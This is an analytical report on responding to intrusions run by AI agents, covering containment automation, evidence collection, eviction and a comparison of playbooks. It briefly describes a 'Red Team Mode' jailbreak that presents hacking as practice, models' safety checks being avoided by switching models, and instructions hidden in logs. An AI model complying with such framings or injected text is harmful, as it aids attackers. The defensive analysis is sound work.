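The formula treats each false isolation as a separate cost, but automatic systems can make the same mistake everywhere at once. If a software update makes every web server behave oddly at the same time, a rule that isolates odd servers will take the whole website down. Losing all ten of a site's servers costs the day's sales, even though losing one may cost almost nothing. Imperial College London's *The UK Cyber Growth Action Plan Brochure* warns that a single misconfiguration or poorly tested patch can have global consequences with no attacker involved. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows machines around the world.

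An attacker could also trigger the containment on purpose to lock users out, which might be all an extortionist needs. If the targets of Storm-0940's password spraying had disabled any account after ten wrong passwords, the group could have locked out all 327 users in little more than a minute at its peak rate, without guessing any password correctly.

A safer trigger is one that an outsider can't produce, such as the use of a decoy key that exists only inside the network. An intruder who recognises the decoy could still use it from 20 machines to have them all isolated. A cap helps by letting the system isolate, say, three servers in an hour before it must call a person. Attackers could try to use up the allowance on unimportant servers before moving to the one they want, so reaching the cap should count as an emergency. Many companies will also exempt their domain controllers and payment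 systems from automatic isolation. Those systems need an analyst who can respond quickly, because the exemption would make them a good place for intruders to work.

Time limits are useful against ordinary false alarms. A 15-minute isolation that an analyst must confirm or release is much less disruptive than one that lasts until somebody notices. But if the server reconnects automatically when nobody answers, the agents can just wait until the isolation ends.

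### How much to automate

Zorz argues for automation because an intrusion that goes from foothold to data theft in minutes is too fast for people to handle alone. The 15-minute column of the time budget supports this. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* goes further and argues that if an attacker uses agents for 90 percent of an attack, defenders must use them for 90 percent of their triage, investigation, remediation and threat hunting.

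Palo Alto Networks sells such systems, and the argument doesn't justify the matching percentages. A team could automate nine tenths of its work and still lose an hour deciding whether to isolate a production server, or automate only triage and a few containment actions and meet the deadline. In *Under 3 Minutes*, Mitiga, another vendor, sets a target of under three minutes for the total response, including triage. That would be fast enough for a 15-minute intrusion, but a buyer would also need to know how often the product disconnects something legitimate.

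The choice is especially difficult for energy networks. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper, argues that they need automated containment because even seconds of disruption can cause outages and safety hazards. But wrongly isolating a grid controller also disrupts the network. Both C and L are therefore very large, and if they are equal, the threshold is 50 percent regardless of their size.

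The NCSC is more cautious. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argues in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. Martin (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works or malware contacts its operator. Automated tools handle such signals well, but defensive work often has none.

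Mistakes also have worse consequences for the defender. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a defender works on live systems, where a patch can take down the VPN or a firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it. He observes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that took down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that did the same, except that they can't confront the attacker.

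This is a stronger argument against automated patching than against automated containment. Software can check whether it has isolated a laptop, and an analyst can release the laptop in minutes. But the software can't easily check whether the intruder has left or moved to another machine, so Chismon's point about missing signals still applies to the end of an incident.

Chismon proposes judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ending one employee's sessions looks safe to automate by those criteria, because it affects one person, who can log in again. Cutting the company's outgoing traffic is also reversible, but its reach and impact are too great. The NCSC's general advice on AI agents, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, also favours using them for repetitive, well-understood, low-risk tasks.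 Chismon suggests starting with something more modest, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts.

The NCSC's longer-term plans are closer to the vendors' position. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response. Computer Weekly reports that Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention". *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC, lists automated mitigation and response among AI's uses for defenders. Chismon objects mainly to relying on agentic defence now. He says that making autonomous defensive actions safe is an unsolved problem, and he tells organisations not to wait for it.

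Martin's post appeared before the South Korean breaches became public and before the ConnectWise compromise. He wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. Incident-response firms have since reported many more breaches. A given alert is now more likely to be real, which strengthens the case for a faster response, but a mistaken isolation is still just as harmful.

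Much of the disagreement is about AI agents that choose their own response, but fast containment often doesn't need such an agent. A fixed rule can isolate a laptop when it uses a decoy key. This involves no language model, and the rule's owner can predict what it will do. Palo Alto Networks objects that scripts and playbooks don't necessarily work outside the situation they were written for. This is a weakness in an investigation but partly an advantage in containment, and the company's Unit 42 team recommends automated playbooks for containment.

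Fixed rules also make it easier to say who is responsible. According to *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, regulation and liability rules assume that a person observes an incident, considers the options and authorises the response. If a preapproved rule takes down a web server, the owner who approved the rule can answer for it, but it is less clear who should answer if an agent weighed several options and chose to take the server down. *Security Autonomy Matrix* deals with this by separating authority, meaning what an agent may do, from autonomy, meaning how independently it may do it. An agent might have authority to disable any account but need a person's approval to disable an administrator's.

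Such an agent would itself be a powerful non-human identity. DIGIT, reporting on the NCSC's guidance, notes that the more autonomy an agent has, the more harm it could do if it malfunctions. An intruder who stole the agent's credentials could disable every administrator in the company and carry on undisturbed. The company can limit that risk by letting the agent disable accounts but not create or delete them, and by keeping a few emergency administrator accounts that the agent can't touch.

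## Investigating, removing the attacker and recovering

Containment blocks the routes the team knows about, but the intruder may still hold passwords and keys, or have left programs that nobody has found. Wiping and reinstalling a server is the surest way to remove such programs from it. This also destroys the evidence of what happened there, including which keys the agents took, so the team needs to copy that evidence first.

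### Evidence that disappears first

CISA asks organisations to practise collecting memory captures, disk images, files and support bundles from all their major platforms. A memory capture copies the contents of a running machine's memory, and a disk image copies everything in its storage. A support bundle is a package of logs and settings that a firewall or similar device produces for its manufacturer's engineers. It may be the only evidence from a device that can't run EDR.

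Practice matters more now because outside help may be slow to arrive. McCarthy and Ramati report that requests to Wiz's response team have tripled and that demand is overwhelming such teams across the industry. A company that waits for outside responders before copying any evidence may lose much of it.

Investigators usually start with whatever will disappear soonest. The times below are typical, and each team should check them against its own systems.

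| Evidence | When it disappears | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and open connections | At restart | Running programs, keys in use, the remote operator's address |
| Temporary cloud machines and containers | Minutes to hours, when the system no longer needs them | Commands and files from one stage of the intrusion |
| Firewall and VPN logs | Hours to days, as new entries overwrite old ones | Connections in and out |
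| Cloud, login and code-repository logs | A week to several months | What each credential did |
| Disks | When the team reinstalls, or earlier for deleted files | Planted programs, scripts, changed settings |

Cloud logs are easy to forget because they expire on their own. Mandiant's median victim took 14 days to notice an intruder, and a log kept for a week covers only half of that time. The team should therefore export these logs on the first day, even if nobody has time to read them yet.

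A team with 200 affected machines can't copy all of them in full, so it makes sense to copy memory and disks from the machines where the intruder entered and those that held powerful credentials, and to use EDR to collect selected files from the rest. The copies belong in storage that the intruder's credentials never had access to.

### What agents leave behind

Agents write down more than people do. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Dekel and Fakterman's report on more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. The agents organised their commands under section headings and wrote long comments. In more than half the campaigns, their scripts also contained notes explaining what the agent was doing and why. Investigators can use these notes to learn what the agent was looking for, which is often unclear from the commands alone.

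In the ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated, the agents passed information from one session to the next in text files. The attacker also had them leave an 80-page report on the company's security, which listed dozens of weaknesses the agents had exploited. The report is a useful first list of things to fix, but the attacker could have left out any route they wanted to keep. The response team also has to check each item against the logs, as with any success that an agent records.

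The fullest records, such as the session histories and configuration files that CrowdStrike recovered, are usually on the attacker's own servers. McCarthy and Ramati reconstructed both sides of one attack from logs that an operator leaked. They add that exposed ARTEX consoles often still have their original password, but a victim that finds one should pass the address to the police or a research company, because logging in could be illegal.

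Even an open server may not contain all the evidence. On another attacker's server, Unit 42 found the agents' configuration but no chat logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the attacker had set to limit storage. That setting doesn't affect the records in OpenAI's safety systems, so the police may be able to request them.

### Separating successes from attempts

Most of what agents try in an intrusion may fail, and investigators have to find the few attempts that worked. McCarthy and Ramati describe a campaign they call ARTEX-Harvester, in which one operator attacked more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The agents tried stolen credentials, open storage, login providers and public sign-up and password-reset pages in parallel. Almost every request came from a different address, with more than 220 addresses used against a single target, so an investigator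 who sorted the log by address could mistake one intruder for many.

The labels the agents gave their work are better for grouping the requests. They included words such as "pentest" and a task number that kept rising. The researchers used these numbers to link victims, which suggests that one count ran across all of them. If so, a gap in the numbers at one company probably means the agents were working on other victims, and doesn't show that logs are missing.

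The labels may also show that two intruders were present. McCarthy and Ramati warn that ARTEX activity comes from many unrelated operators, and removing one does not remove another who got in through the same flaw.

The timing of commands also helps investigators distinguish the operator from the agent. In Faisal's account, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when the agent was. A slow stretch may therefore be where the operator stepped in, and what they did there is a good clue to their objective. Investigators first have to correct for differences between the machines' clocks, because if two servers' clocks differ by a minute, about 40 of the agent's commands could appear in the wrong order.

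The team can then mark each attempt as failed, successful or unclear. A new program on the server, a new login token or an unusually large reply is better evidence of success than a web server's "OK" code, which many sites also send with error pages. A refusal in a cloud log shows only that one action failed. It is safest to treat unclear attempts as successes until other evidence settles them.

A failed login also matters if the intruder entered the right password and only the second login step stopped them. The account is safe for now, but the intruder knows the password.

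### Following each credential

After finding a successful attack, the investigator needs to determine what the intruder gained from it. One of ARTEX-Harvester's successful attacks began with a stolen login for a company's code repositories. The operator read the private code and then created branches that the company's build system trusted. The operator used those branches to reach the cloud environment and copy the build system's secrets.

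Meanwhile, the same operator used a token stolen from one application's container to start new containers with access to the whole underlying machine. There, the operator copied the tokens of every other service. One of them, which belonged to a program that manages certificates, gave access to the deployment system's secrets, and those secrets gave the operator control of the entire cluster of machines.

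Searching in rounds is more complete than asking only what the first token was for, which would have turned up one application. In each round, the team lists every credential the intruder could have read on each compromised system, whether or not a log shows its use, and then looks for everywhere each credential worked. The team adds any new system to those it needs to check, and the search ends when a round adds none.

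The list should include passwords the intruder may still be guessing. The FBI reports that ARTEX users collected Windows service tickets. An attacker can use these tickets on their own computer to guess the passwords of service accounts, so the victim has no log of the guesses. ARTEX users also read the local administrator passwords that Windows stores in the company directory, so the team has to replace every password that the stolen account could be used to read.

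Shortening the list by testing which keys still work can miss critical ones. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found that sorting by this test alone misses 46 percent of them, presumably because a scanner often can't test a password for an internal system (The Hacker News, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break*, 2026).

### Using AI to read the logs

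Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to investigate, remove the attacker and recover after an intrusion in July 2026. *One breach, please, and make no mistakes* (Kramarz, 2026) lists it among attacks by agents built inside AI labs. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. They gained full control of production machines 4 hours and 53 minutes after their first foothold. Grouping related actions left about 6,280 clusters, still too many for a small team to read quickly.

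Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's first attempt failed because the commercial models' safety checks couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

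Hugging Face gives no error rate for the analysis. The worst mistake would be to mark an attacker's successful action as a failure, so people should check a sample of the actions that the model marked as failures. The model should also be unable to change anything, since an attacker can hide instructions in a log as easily as in an email or invoice.

### Removing every way back in

The order of eviction depends on what each foothold lets the intruder do. The intruder's programs on a server have to go first, because they can read a new password as soon as the team installs it there. Accounts and keys that can create others come next, followed by the keys that sign logins, and then ordinary passwords. Containment has to stay in place during all of these steps.

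Responders should also keep the plan from the intruder. Kramarz recommends a separate communication channel for incidents, because an attack may affect the usual one. An intruder who can read the company's email could learn when the eviction is planned and add another foothold beforehand.

**Web shells and remote-access tools.** A web shell is a script on a web server that runs commands sent to it over the web. In one case Faisal describes, an agent put five versions of a web shell in more than 40 places in 26 minutes. A search for exact copies of the first version would have missed the others. The FBI adds that some ARTEX users planted shells through a database's log files and others set up remote control on internal database servers. Rebuilding the server is safer than deleting the shells one by one, but the team has to inspect the data before restoring it.

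Rebuilding helps only if the new copy is clean. The attacker in Unit 42's case triggered unauthorised software builds, and reinstalling from one of those could let the attacker back in. The team should use code and backups from before the first sign of intrusion and compare recent builds with approved changes. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images this way and found them clean.

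**New accounts and added keys.** The FBI found new accounts with administrator rights, new SSH keys (which open remote sessions on servers) and credentials added to existing cloud applications. An added credential is easy to miss because the application is legitimate, so the application's owner has to identify each credential. ARTEX users also took over accounts by resetting their passwords. The team needs to check the recovery address and registered login devices on those accounts too, or the intruder can reset the password again.

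**Forged tokens.** Changing an administrator's password doesn't stop an intruder who can forge the administrator's login token, as VAPOR PANDA's agents did. The team has to replace the key that signs the tokens and make the application reject the old key at once, rather than accept both for a time as in routine rotation.

### Why the Kerberos key needs two resets

Windows networks use Kerberos, a login system in which a domain controller gives each user an encrypted ticket that their computer presents to access other services. The key that protects these tickets comes from the password of an account called krbtgt. Anyone who steals the key can forge a ticket for any user in the domain. The FBI lists this theft among observed ARTEX activity.

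Domain controllers store the account's current and previous passwords and accept tickets made with either, so that a routine change doesn't interrupt everyone's work. After one reset, the stolen key still works because it has become the previous key.

| Moment | Current key | Previous key | Can the intruder use a ticket forged with key A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the theft | A (stolen) | An older key | Yes |
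| After the first reset | B | A (stolen) | Yes |
| After the second reset | C | B | No |

Administrators normally wait between the two resets until every domain controller has the new password and the old tickets have expired, which takes ten hours by default. Doing the second reset immediately shuts the intruder out sooner, but it can break logins and services across the company. It may still be the better choice when a theft is known and containment is weak.

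Two resets won't lock out an intruder who can still copy keys from a domain controller, because the intruder can steal key C as well. Before the resets, the team has to clean the domain controllers and remove the intruder's control of any account with the right to copy password data. Afterwards, every domain controller should show the date of the second reset.

### Why rotating one credential at a time can fail

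The Kerberos problem applies more generally, because an agent that holds two keys can use one to replace the other. In the ARTEX-Harvester case, if the company had changed the deployment system's secrets first, the operator could have used the application's token to follow the same path again and read the new secrets.

If key A gives access to key B, the team should replace A first. If each key can be used to replace the other, the team has to disable both before issuing a new version of either. Drawing the links between keys on a whiteboard takes about an hour and can keep the team from having to evict the attacker again.

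Gradual rotation has the same weakness as gradual containment. Replacing 20 stolen keys at a rate of one every six minutes would take two hours. Faisal reports an agent that ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity. At that pace, an agent could run nearly 700 commands during the rotation, and it might need only one to create another key.

Companies are often much slower than that. GitGuardian found that 64 percent of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The Hacker News links the delay to companies not knowing what a change will break. During an eviction, the team can disable all the stolen keys at once, so the intruder has no working key left to make another with, and then repair whatever stops working.

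### A server, a cloud key and a partner connection

Suppose agents entered a delivery company's parcel-tracking server through a page that accepted any uploaded file. They planted a web shell and found a cloud key on the server. They used that key to create a second one and to add their own credential to the application that a billing supplier uses to connect. The team has already isolated the server, disabled the first key and suspended the supplier's connection.

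| Step | What the team does | Check that closes the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the server's memory and disk, and exports the cloud and sign-in logs | The copies open on another machine |
| 2 | Looks up everything the first key created, then disables the second key and removes the added credential together | Both fail when the team tries them |
| 3 | Traces all three credentials to every place they worked | Another search finds no new system or credential |
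| 4 | Rebuilds the server from code older than the intrusion and fixes the upload page | The page rejects a harmless test script |
| 5 | Gives the server a new key with fewer rights | Parcel tracking works, and the key can't create other keys |
| 6 | Asks the supplier to investigate its own systems and replace its credential | The old credential fails, and the supplier recognises the only one left |
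| 7 | Reconnects the server, then the supplier | Both contact only the systems they need |

If the team finds another credential in step 3, it returns to step 2 and disables that credential before tracing the rest, because tracing could take a day.

Step 5 has to follow step 4, or the web shell could read the new key. The supplier comes last because the delivery company can't inspect the supplier's network and has to rely on the supplier's assurance, which may take a week. Parcel tracking can resume without the supplier while staff send the billing files by hand.

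The check in step 6 is the weakest because it shows only that the intruder's known credentials no longer work, and the agents may also have got into the supplier's systems. The delivery company could reconnect with read-only access at first and restore full access once the supplier has finished its investigation.

### Fixing the flaw and watching for a return

An agent can repeat a successful break-in within minutes of a server coming back online, so the original flaw has to be fixed first. At Hugging Face, the intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing machine in two ways. The company blocked both, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened the rules on what its clusters would run.

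A team can test the repair by repeating the original attack in a harmless form, and it should also try close variations. Faisal describes an agent that failed to get credentials from an older version of a cloud service and then succeeded with the newer one. Such an agent would easily get around a repair that blocks only the exact request in the log.

Disabled keys and the addresses of deleted web shells can serve as decoys. An attempt to use one means that the intruder is back or that someone forgot to update a program, and the team can set alerts for such attempts with little effort. Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, after an intruder spread through several of its clusters over a weekend.

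How long to keep watching depends on how noisy a returning intruder would be. Kramarz expects attacks to become quieter once people train or prompt agents to put stealth before speed. If the team has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing a quiet intruder, the chance of missing them for 30 days is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent, and the chance of missing them for 90 days is about 1 percent.

This calculation assumes that the intruder is active every day and that each day gives a fresh chance of detection. An operator with hundreds of other targets may leave a stolen password unused for months. Close monitoring can end after three months, but the alerts on old credentials should stay on.

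### Telling customers

Customers may need to act before the investigation is over. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion the same week it detected it, while still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This was probably unnecessary for many of them, but replacing a token is quick, and waiting could have given the intruder more time to use a stolen one.

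CISA refers service providers to *Communicating Under Pressure*, guidance it wrote with the FBI and international partners. A supplier like ConnectWise has a particular reason to be specific, because it can't see everything that happens in its customers' systems. Customers need to know which application or credential the intruder used, between what times, and what to look for in their own logs. They also need to know whether the agents added credentials elsewhere in their systems, because they would then have to evict the intruder themselves.

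## How the advice compares with existing incident-response playbooks

Most incident-response playbooks are based on a few public references. The best known is the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* from NIST, the US standards institute. Its second revision, published in 2012, divides incident response into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Many playbooks still follow that cycle, although NIST replaced the guide with Revision 3 in April 2025. Revision 3 leaves out most of the procedures because NIST judged that the details change too often for a fixed document. It organizes incident response under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

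CISA published playbooks for US federal civilian agencies in November 2021, based on the phases in NIST's 2012 guide. Mandiant's own earlier guides include ones on containing ransomware (2019), removing a group that forged login tokens for Microsoft 365 (2021), and destructive attacks (2022). These earlier Mandiant guides resemble the 2026 guide more than NIST's does, because they list settings for administrators to change and contain little about organising a team.

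The newer advice comes from Google's guide, CISA's alert, the FBI's notices and an FBI campaign called Countershift. *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026) lists the campaign's six recommended actions. The table compares this advice with the older playbooks, with each 2026 item listed under its source.

| Stage | Older playbooks | Advice from 2026 | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
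| Reducing exposure | Mandiant: restrict administrators' accounts and traffic between Windows machines | CISA: the same kind of hardening, starting with internet-facing systems | Emphasis |
| Detection | NIST: collect logs and learn what normal activity looks like | Google's guide: detection achieves little if the attacker still reaches the objective | Speed |
| Ranking alerts | NIST: rank incidents by their impact and how hard recovery will be | Kutscher: treat routine malware alerts as possible major intrusions | Substance, in part |
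| Authorising containment | NIST: set the team's authority in advance | CISA: named people take tested actions. FBI: core actions run automatically | Emphasis for CISA, substance for the FBI |
| Watching an intruder | CISA in 2021: weigh a fuller picture against the risk of letting the intruder stay | FBI: cut off access first and review afterwards | Substance |
| Collecting evidence | CISA in 2021: collect it before eradication | CISA: practise collecting it quickly on every major platform | Speed |
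| Eviction | CISA in 2021: first account for every way back in | Unit 42: cut many routes at once | Order and speed |
| Recovery | NIST: restore clean systems and confirm that they work | gHale, on Countershift: plan to keep essential services running meanwhile | Emphasis |
| Rehearsal | NIST: review the plan at least once a year | CISA: rehearse specific kinds of agent-run incident regularly | Emphasis |

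### Who authorises containment

CISA's advice to preapprove containment dates back to at least 2012, when NIST's guide advised organisations to document the response team's authority to disconnect equipment and to choose containment strategies in advance. CISA's alert is more specific and calls for designated users and tested actions. A policy that gives "the incident response team" authority to disconnect servers would satisfy the 2012 guide, but may not help an analyst who is alone at night and unsure whether it covers the payment server.

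The FBI goes further in its December 5 announcement, which recommends configuring core containment actions, such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems, to run automatically. Security staff then review what happened and decide what else to do. Five days earlier, Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, had described a larger role for people. He asked organisations to decide which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service, according to *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026).

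NIST's examples for the 2024 version of its framework already included security tools that contain an incident automatically and outside providers that contain it for a customer. But NIST listed automatic action as one option beside manual action, whereas the FBI now recommends it as the default for the most urgent steps, which is probably the largest change in the table. The FBI's two statements are compatible if an organisation revokes ordinary credentials automatically and keeps a person in charge of anything that could cut off water or power.

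### Whether to watch before acting

Experienced responders have long advised against removing an intruder piece by piece. An intruder who loses one of five accounts learns that the defenders are looking, and may switch to another account, create new ones, or delete the evidence. For this reason, a 2020 joint advisory from five countries' cyber agencies listed resetting passwords and blocking the attacker's addresses too early among common mistakes. CISA's 2021 playbook tells agencies to account for every means of persistent access before they begin eradication.

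However, the older references disagree about how long to wait before containing an intrusion. NIST warned in 2012 that delaying containment is dangerous because the attacker could gain more rights or compromise other systems. It allowed monitoring only after moving the attacker into a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and consulting lawyers. It also warned that an organisation may be liable if it knowingly lets a compromise continue and the attacker uses its systems against others. That warning fits GTIG's cloud case, in which the agents' traffic came from the victim's own addresses.

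Waiting makes sense when the investigation will take less time than the intruder needs. Suppose the team can either evict the intruder now, with a chance *a* of finding every foothold, or investigate for a time *T* and then evict with a higher chance *b*. Let *m* be the intruder's median remaining time to the objective. If the intruder is equally likely to succeed in any given hour, the chance that they haven't succeeded by time *T* is 2^(−T/m). Waiting is then the better choice when

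b × 2^(−T/m) > a, or equivalently T < m × log₂(b/a)

If *a* is 30 percent and *b* is 90 percent, the longest worthwhile investigation is about 1.6 times the intruder's median remaining time.

| Median time the intruder still needs | Longest investigation worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| 60 days | 95 days |
| 3 hours | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 24 minutes |

Few teams can establish the full scope of an intrusion in under five hours, so the older advice to do so before containing anything no longer holds when the intrusion is fast. If the intruder needs three more hours and the team investigates for a day without containing anything, the team's chance of success falls from 30 percent to well under 1 percent.

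The limit for the slow intruder is too high because the formula leaves out losses that occur long before the intruder reaches a final objective, such as the documents a spy copies every day. Still, spending a week quietly investigating a spy who has been present for months allows much less harm than waiting a week while agents collect passwords.

A third option is to contain what the team knows about, investigate, and then evict. Suppose containment raises the intruder's median remaining time from three hours to two days, but also warns the intruder, which lowers the chance of a complete eviction later to 70 percent. After a day's investigation, the overall chance of success is 0.7 × 2^(−24/48), or about 49 percent. That is better than evicting at once and far better than watching. The old advice to understand the full scope first therefore still applies to eviction, once containment has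 given the team enough time to follow it.

Hiding the response from the intruder may also help less against agents. A human intruder who suddenly loses access to an account will probably suspect discovery. An agent's attempts fail constantly, and ARTEX's planner looks for another route whether a defender closed the first one or it never worked. An operator who reads the session history could still notice the response, as VAPOR PANDA's might have, but an operator with hundreds of targets is less likely to read it.

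Some intrusions are still slow. Median dwell time rose to 14 days, which Kutscher attributes largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Such a worker has a real account and a manager who expects them at meetings. The right first step is usually a discreet investigation with HR, unless the worker begins copying data.

One intrusion can also call for both approaches. Storm-0940 often broke in quickly and then set up ways to stay. If a team finds such an intruder after six weeks, the fast part is over, and a few days spent tracing every foothold may do more good than an immediate password reset. If the agents then start reading mailboxes in bulk, the team has to act on what it has found so far.

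### How alerts are ranked

NIST's 2012 guide ranks incidents by their effect on the organisation's work, their effect on its information, and the effort needed to recover. The first signs of an agent-run intrusion rank near the bottom by those criteria. For example, when an agent checks what a stolen cloud key allows, it hasn't yet stopped any service or taken any data. The guide also asks handlers to consider the likely future impact, but an analyst can't judge that without knowing what the key gives access to.

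Kutscher's advice changes this ranking by treating routine malware alerts as serious, because such an alert may be the only warning before a second criminal group starts work. The evidence for this advice concerns people passing access to each other. The advice applies to agents by analogy, since they also move quickly from a minor foothold to a serious one.

A team can't treat every minor alert as urgent. Handling 200 a day at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours, or four analysts who do nothing else. It's better to promote only the minor alerts that involve something with broad access. Malware on an administrator's laptop, for example, is more urgent than the same malware on a receptionist's. Countershift's second action, knowing what each software key can reach and how to shut it off, would supply much of the information for this ranking. An alert about a key could then list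 its permissions, so analysts wouldn't have to look them up during the incident.

### How often to rehearse

None of the agencies specifies how often to hold exercises. The FBI's earlier campaign, Operation Winter Shield, advised "periodic" exercises with everyone who would take part in a response, according to Alston Privacy's *FBI launches Operation Winter Shield*. CISA now writes "regularly", but either word could describe an exercise held every other year.

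The yearly plan review that NIST recommends is too slow for this threat. An organisation that reviewed its plan in June 2026, the month before ARTEX appeared, would not have reviewed it again until June 2027.

The parts of a plan also go out of date at different rates. A list of who may isolate which server becomes wrong whenever someone changes jobs or moves a service, so a short monthly test of one or two containment actions is reasonable. A full exercise with executives, lawyers and the press office tests decisions that change less often, so once a year may be enough. Surprise matters as much as frequency, because an announced daytime exercise doesn't test whether the night analyst can find the list.

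The UK has begun to organise more realistic tests. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) describes a new scheme in which NCSC-assured companies simulate real attackers against critical organisations, to test whether those organisations can prevent, detect and respond to an attack. Such a simulation measures the whole response, including delays such as finding the right phone number. It is expensive, and few small organisations will buy one.

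### A new paradigm or the same attacks done faster

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a "new paradigm", which seems at odds with CISA's view that only the speed and scale of attacks have grown. The NCSC agrees with CISA. Martin quotes the NCSC's view that the tools provide "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", and that organisations could prevent nearly everything the agency has seen by following best practice.

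The two sides agree on most of the facts. Google's own September report found that the attacks combined known techniques quickly, and CISA and the NCSC accept that attacks are now faster and more numerous. Martin adds that the NCSC credits the frameworks with searching exhaustively, learning instantly from failure and costing little, and calls the result "an uplift in capability".

The remaining dispute is partly about what has to change before the word "paradigm" fits. If the methods have to change, CISA is right, because a password that no attacker can reuse works as well against an agent as against a person, and neither can attack a server that has been removed. But some defences depend on attackers being slow or few. Small companies relied on being too obscure to be worth a skilled attacker's time, and response teams relied on having an hour to find a manager. Agents weaken both defences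 without using any new techniques. Google's phrase therefore fits containment fairly well but prevention rather badly.

The NCSC complicated its position on December 1, when it wrote of a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability and of frontier models changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". Its earlier statement about familiar weaknesses concerns attacks that organisations have already reported, most of which used cheap models. The December statement concerns what the strongest models can do in tests, which attackers may be able to do more widely before long. An organisation that plans only for the attacks of November 2026 could find its plan out of date fairly soon.

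The attacker's skill also matters. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Groups like Salt Typhoon have long used these methods, but they are new to beginners, so a company that once faced only beginners with simple scanners now faces beginners with much better tools.

### Where the two descriptions lead to different spending

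A board that reads about a new paradigm is likely to ask for new products and an incident-response contract, but it has more reason to pay for overdue maintenance if it reads that the weaknesses are old. The NCSC wants urgent investment in resilience after years of "tech on the cheap". Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, calls the attacks the "new normal" of background activity on the internet and asks organisations to know, manage and minimise what they expose. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher urges a shift from "reactive recovery to proactive containment", which points towards faster detection and response.

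A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of spending interact:

expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of entry × chance that containment fails × loss per intrusion

Suppose a company faces 40 serious attempts a year, and 5 percent of them get in. Its team fails to contain 60 percent of those in time, and each failure costs $500,000. The expected annual loss is $600,000. Now suppose AI agents double the number of attempts and raise the containment failure rate to 90 percent because the team is too slow.

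| What the company does | Chance of entry | Chance that containment fails | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 90% | $1.8 million |
| Faster containment | 5% | 30% | $600,000 |
| Better prevention | 1% | 90% | $360,000 |
| Both | 1% | 30% | $120,000 |

The figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the order of the middle rows. But because the factors multiply, each measure saves less once the other is in place. In this example, faster containment saves $1.2 million a year for a company with poor prevention and only $240,000 for one with good prevention. A company with many forgotten portals would usually do better to remove them first, since this is cheap and also prevents thefts like the South Korean ones, which containment comes too late to stop. A company that has already removed them, or whose main risk is a supplier it can't inspect, gains more from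 faster response.

CISA recommends layers of defences instead of choosing between them. Zorz notes the agency's view that none is enough alone. This is sound advice, but it doesn't tell a company that can fund only one project this year which to choose.

### Alerts from other countries

Several governments issued warnings within about a week of CISA's. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped carry out the intrusion, affecting organisations and critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors. In Germany, Claudia Plattner, head of the federal information security office, warned of an "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous ones become very cheap. Canada's cyber agency contributed to CISA's alert. In line with the advice about exposure, the Canadian government also said it might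 temporarily take some public web pages and services offline while it installs patches.

Italy's agency gave the most detail, describing campaigns that used DeepSeek Harness, another agent framework, with an added "Red Team Mode" whose instructions present hacking tasks to the model as practice exercises. One agent coordinated five others, which gathered information, mapped targets, found vulnerabilities, broke in and kept access. The agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours, and in some cases wrote malicious code during the attack to get past security tools.

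The last point slightly complicates CISA's description. Attackers have written custom malware for decades, but it used to take a skilled person's time, which helped security tools that recognise known malicious files. If agents can write new code for each victim, those tools become less useful even though the technique is the same.

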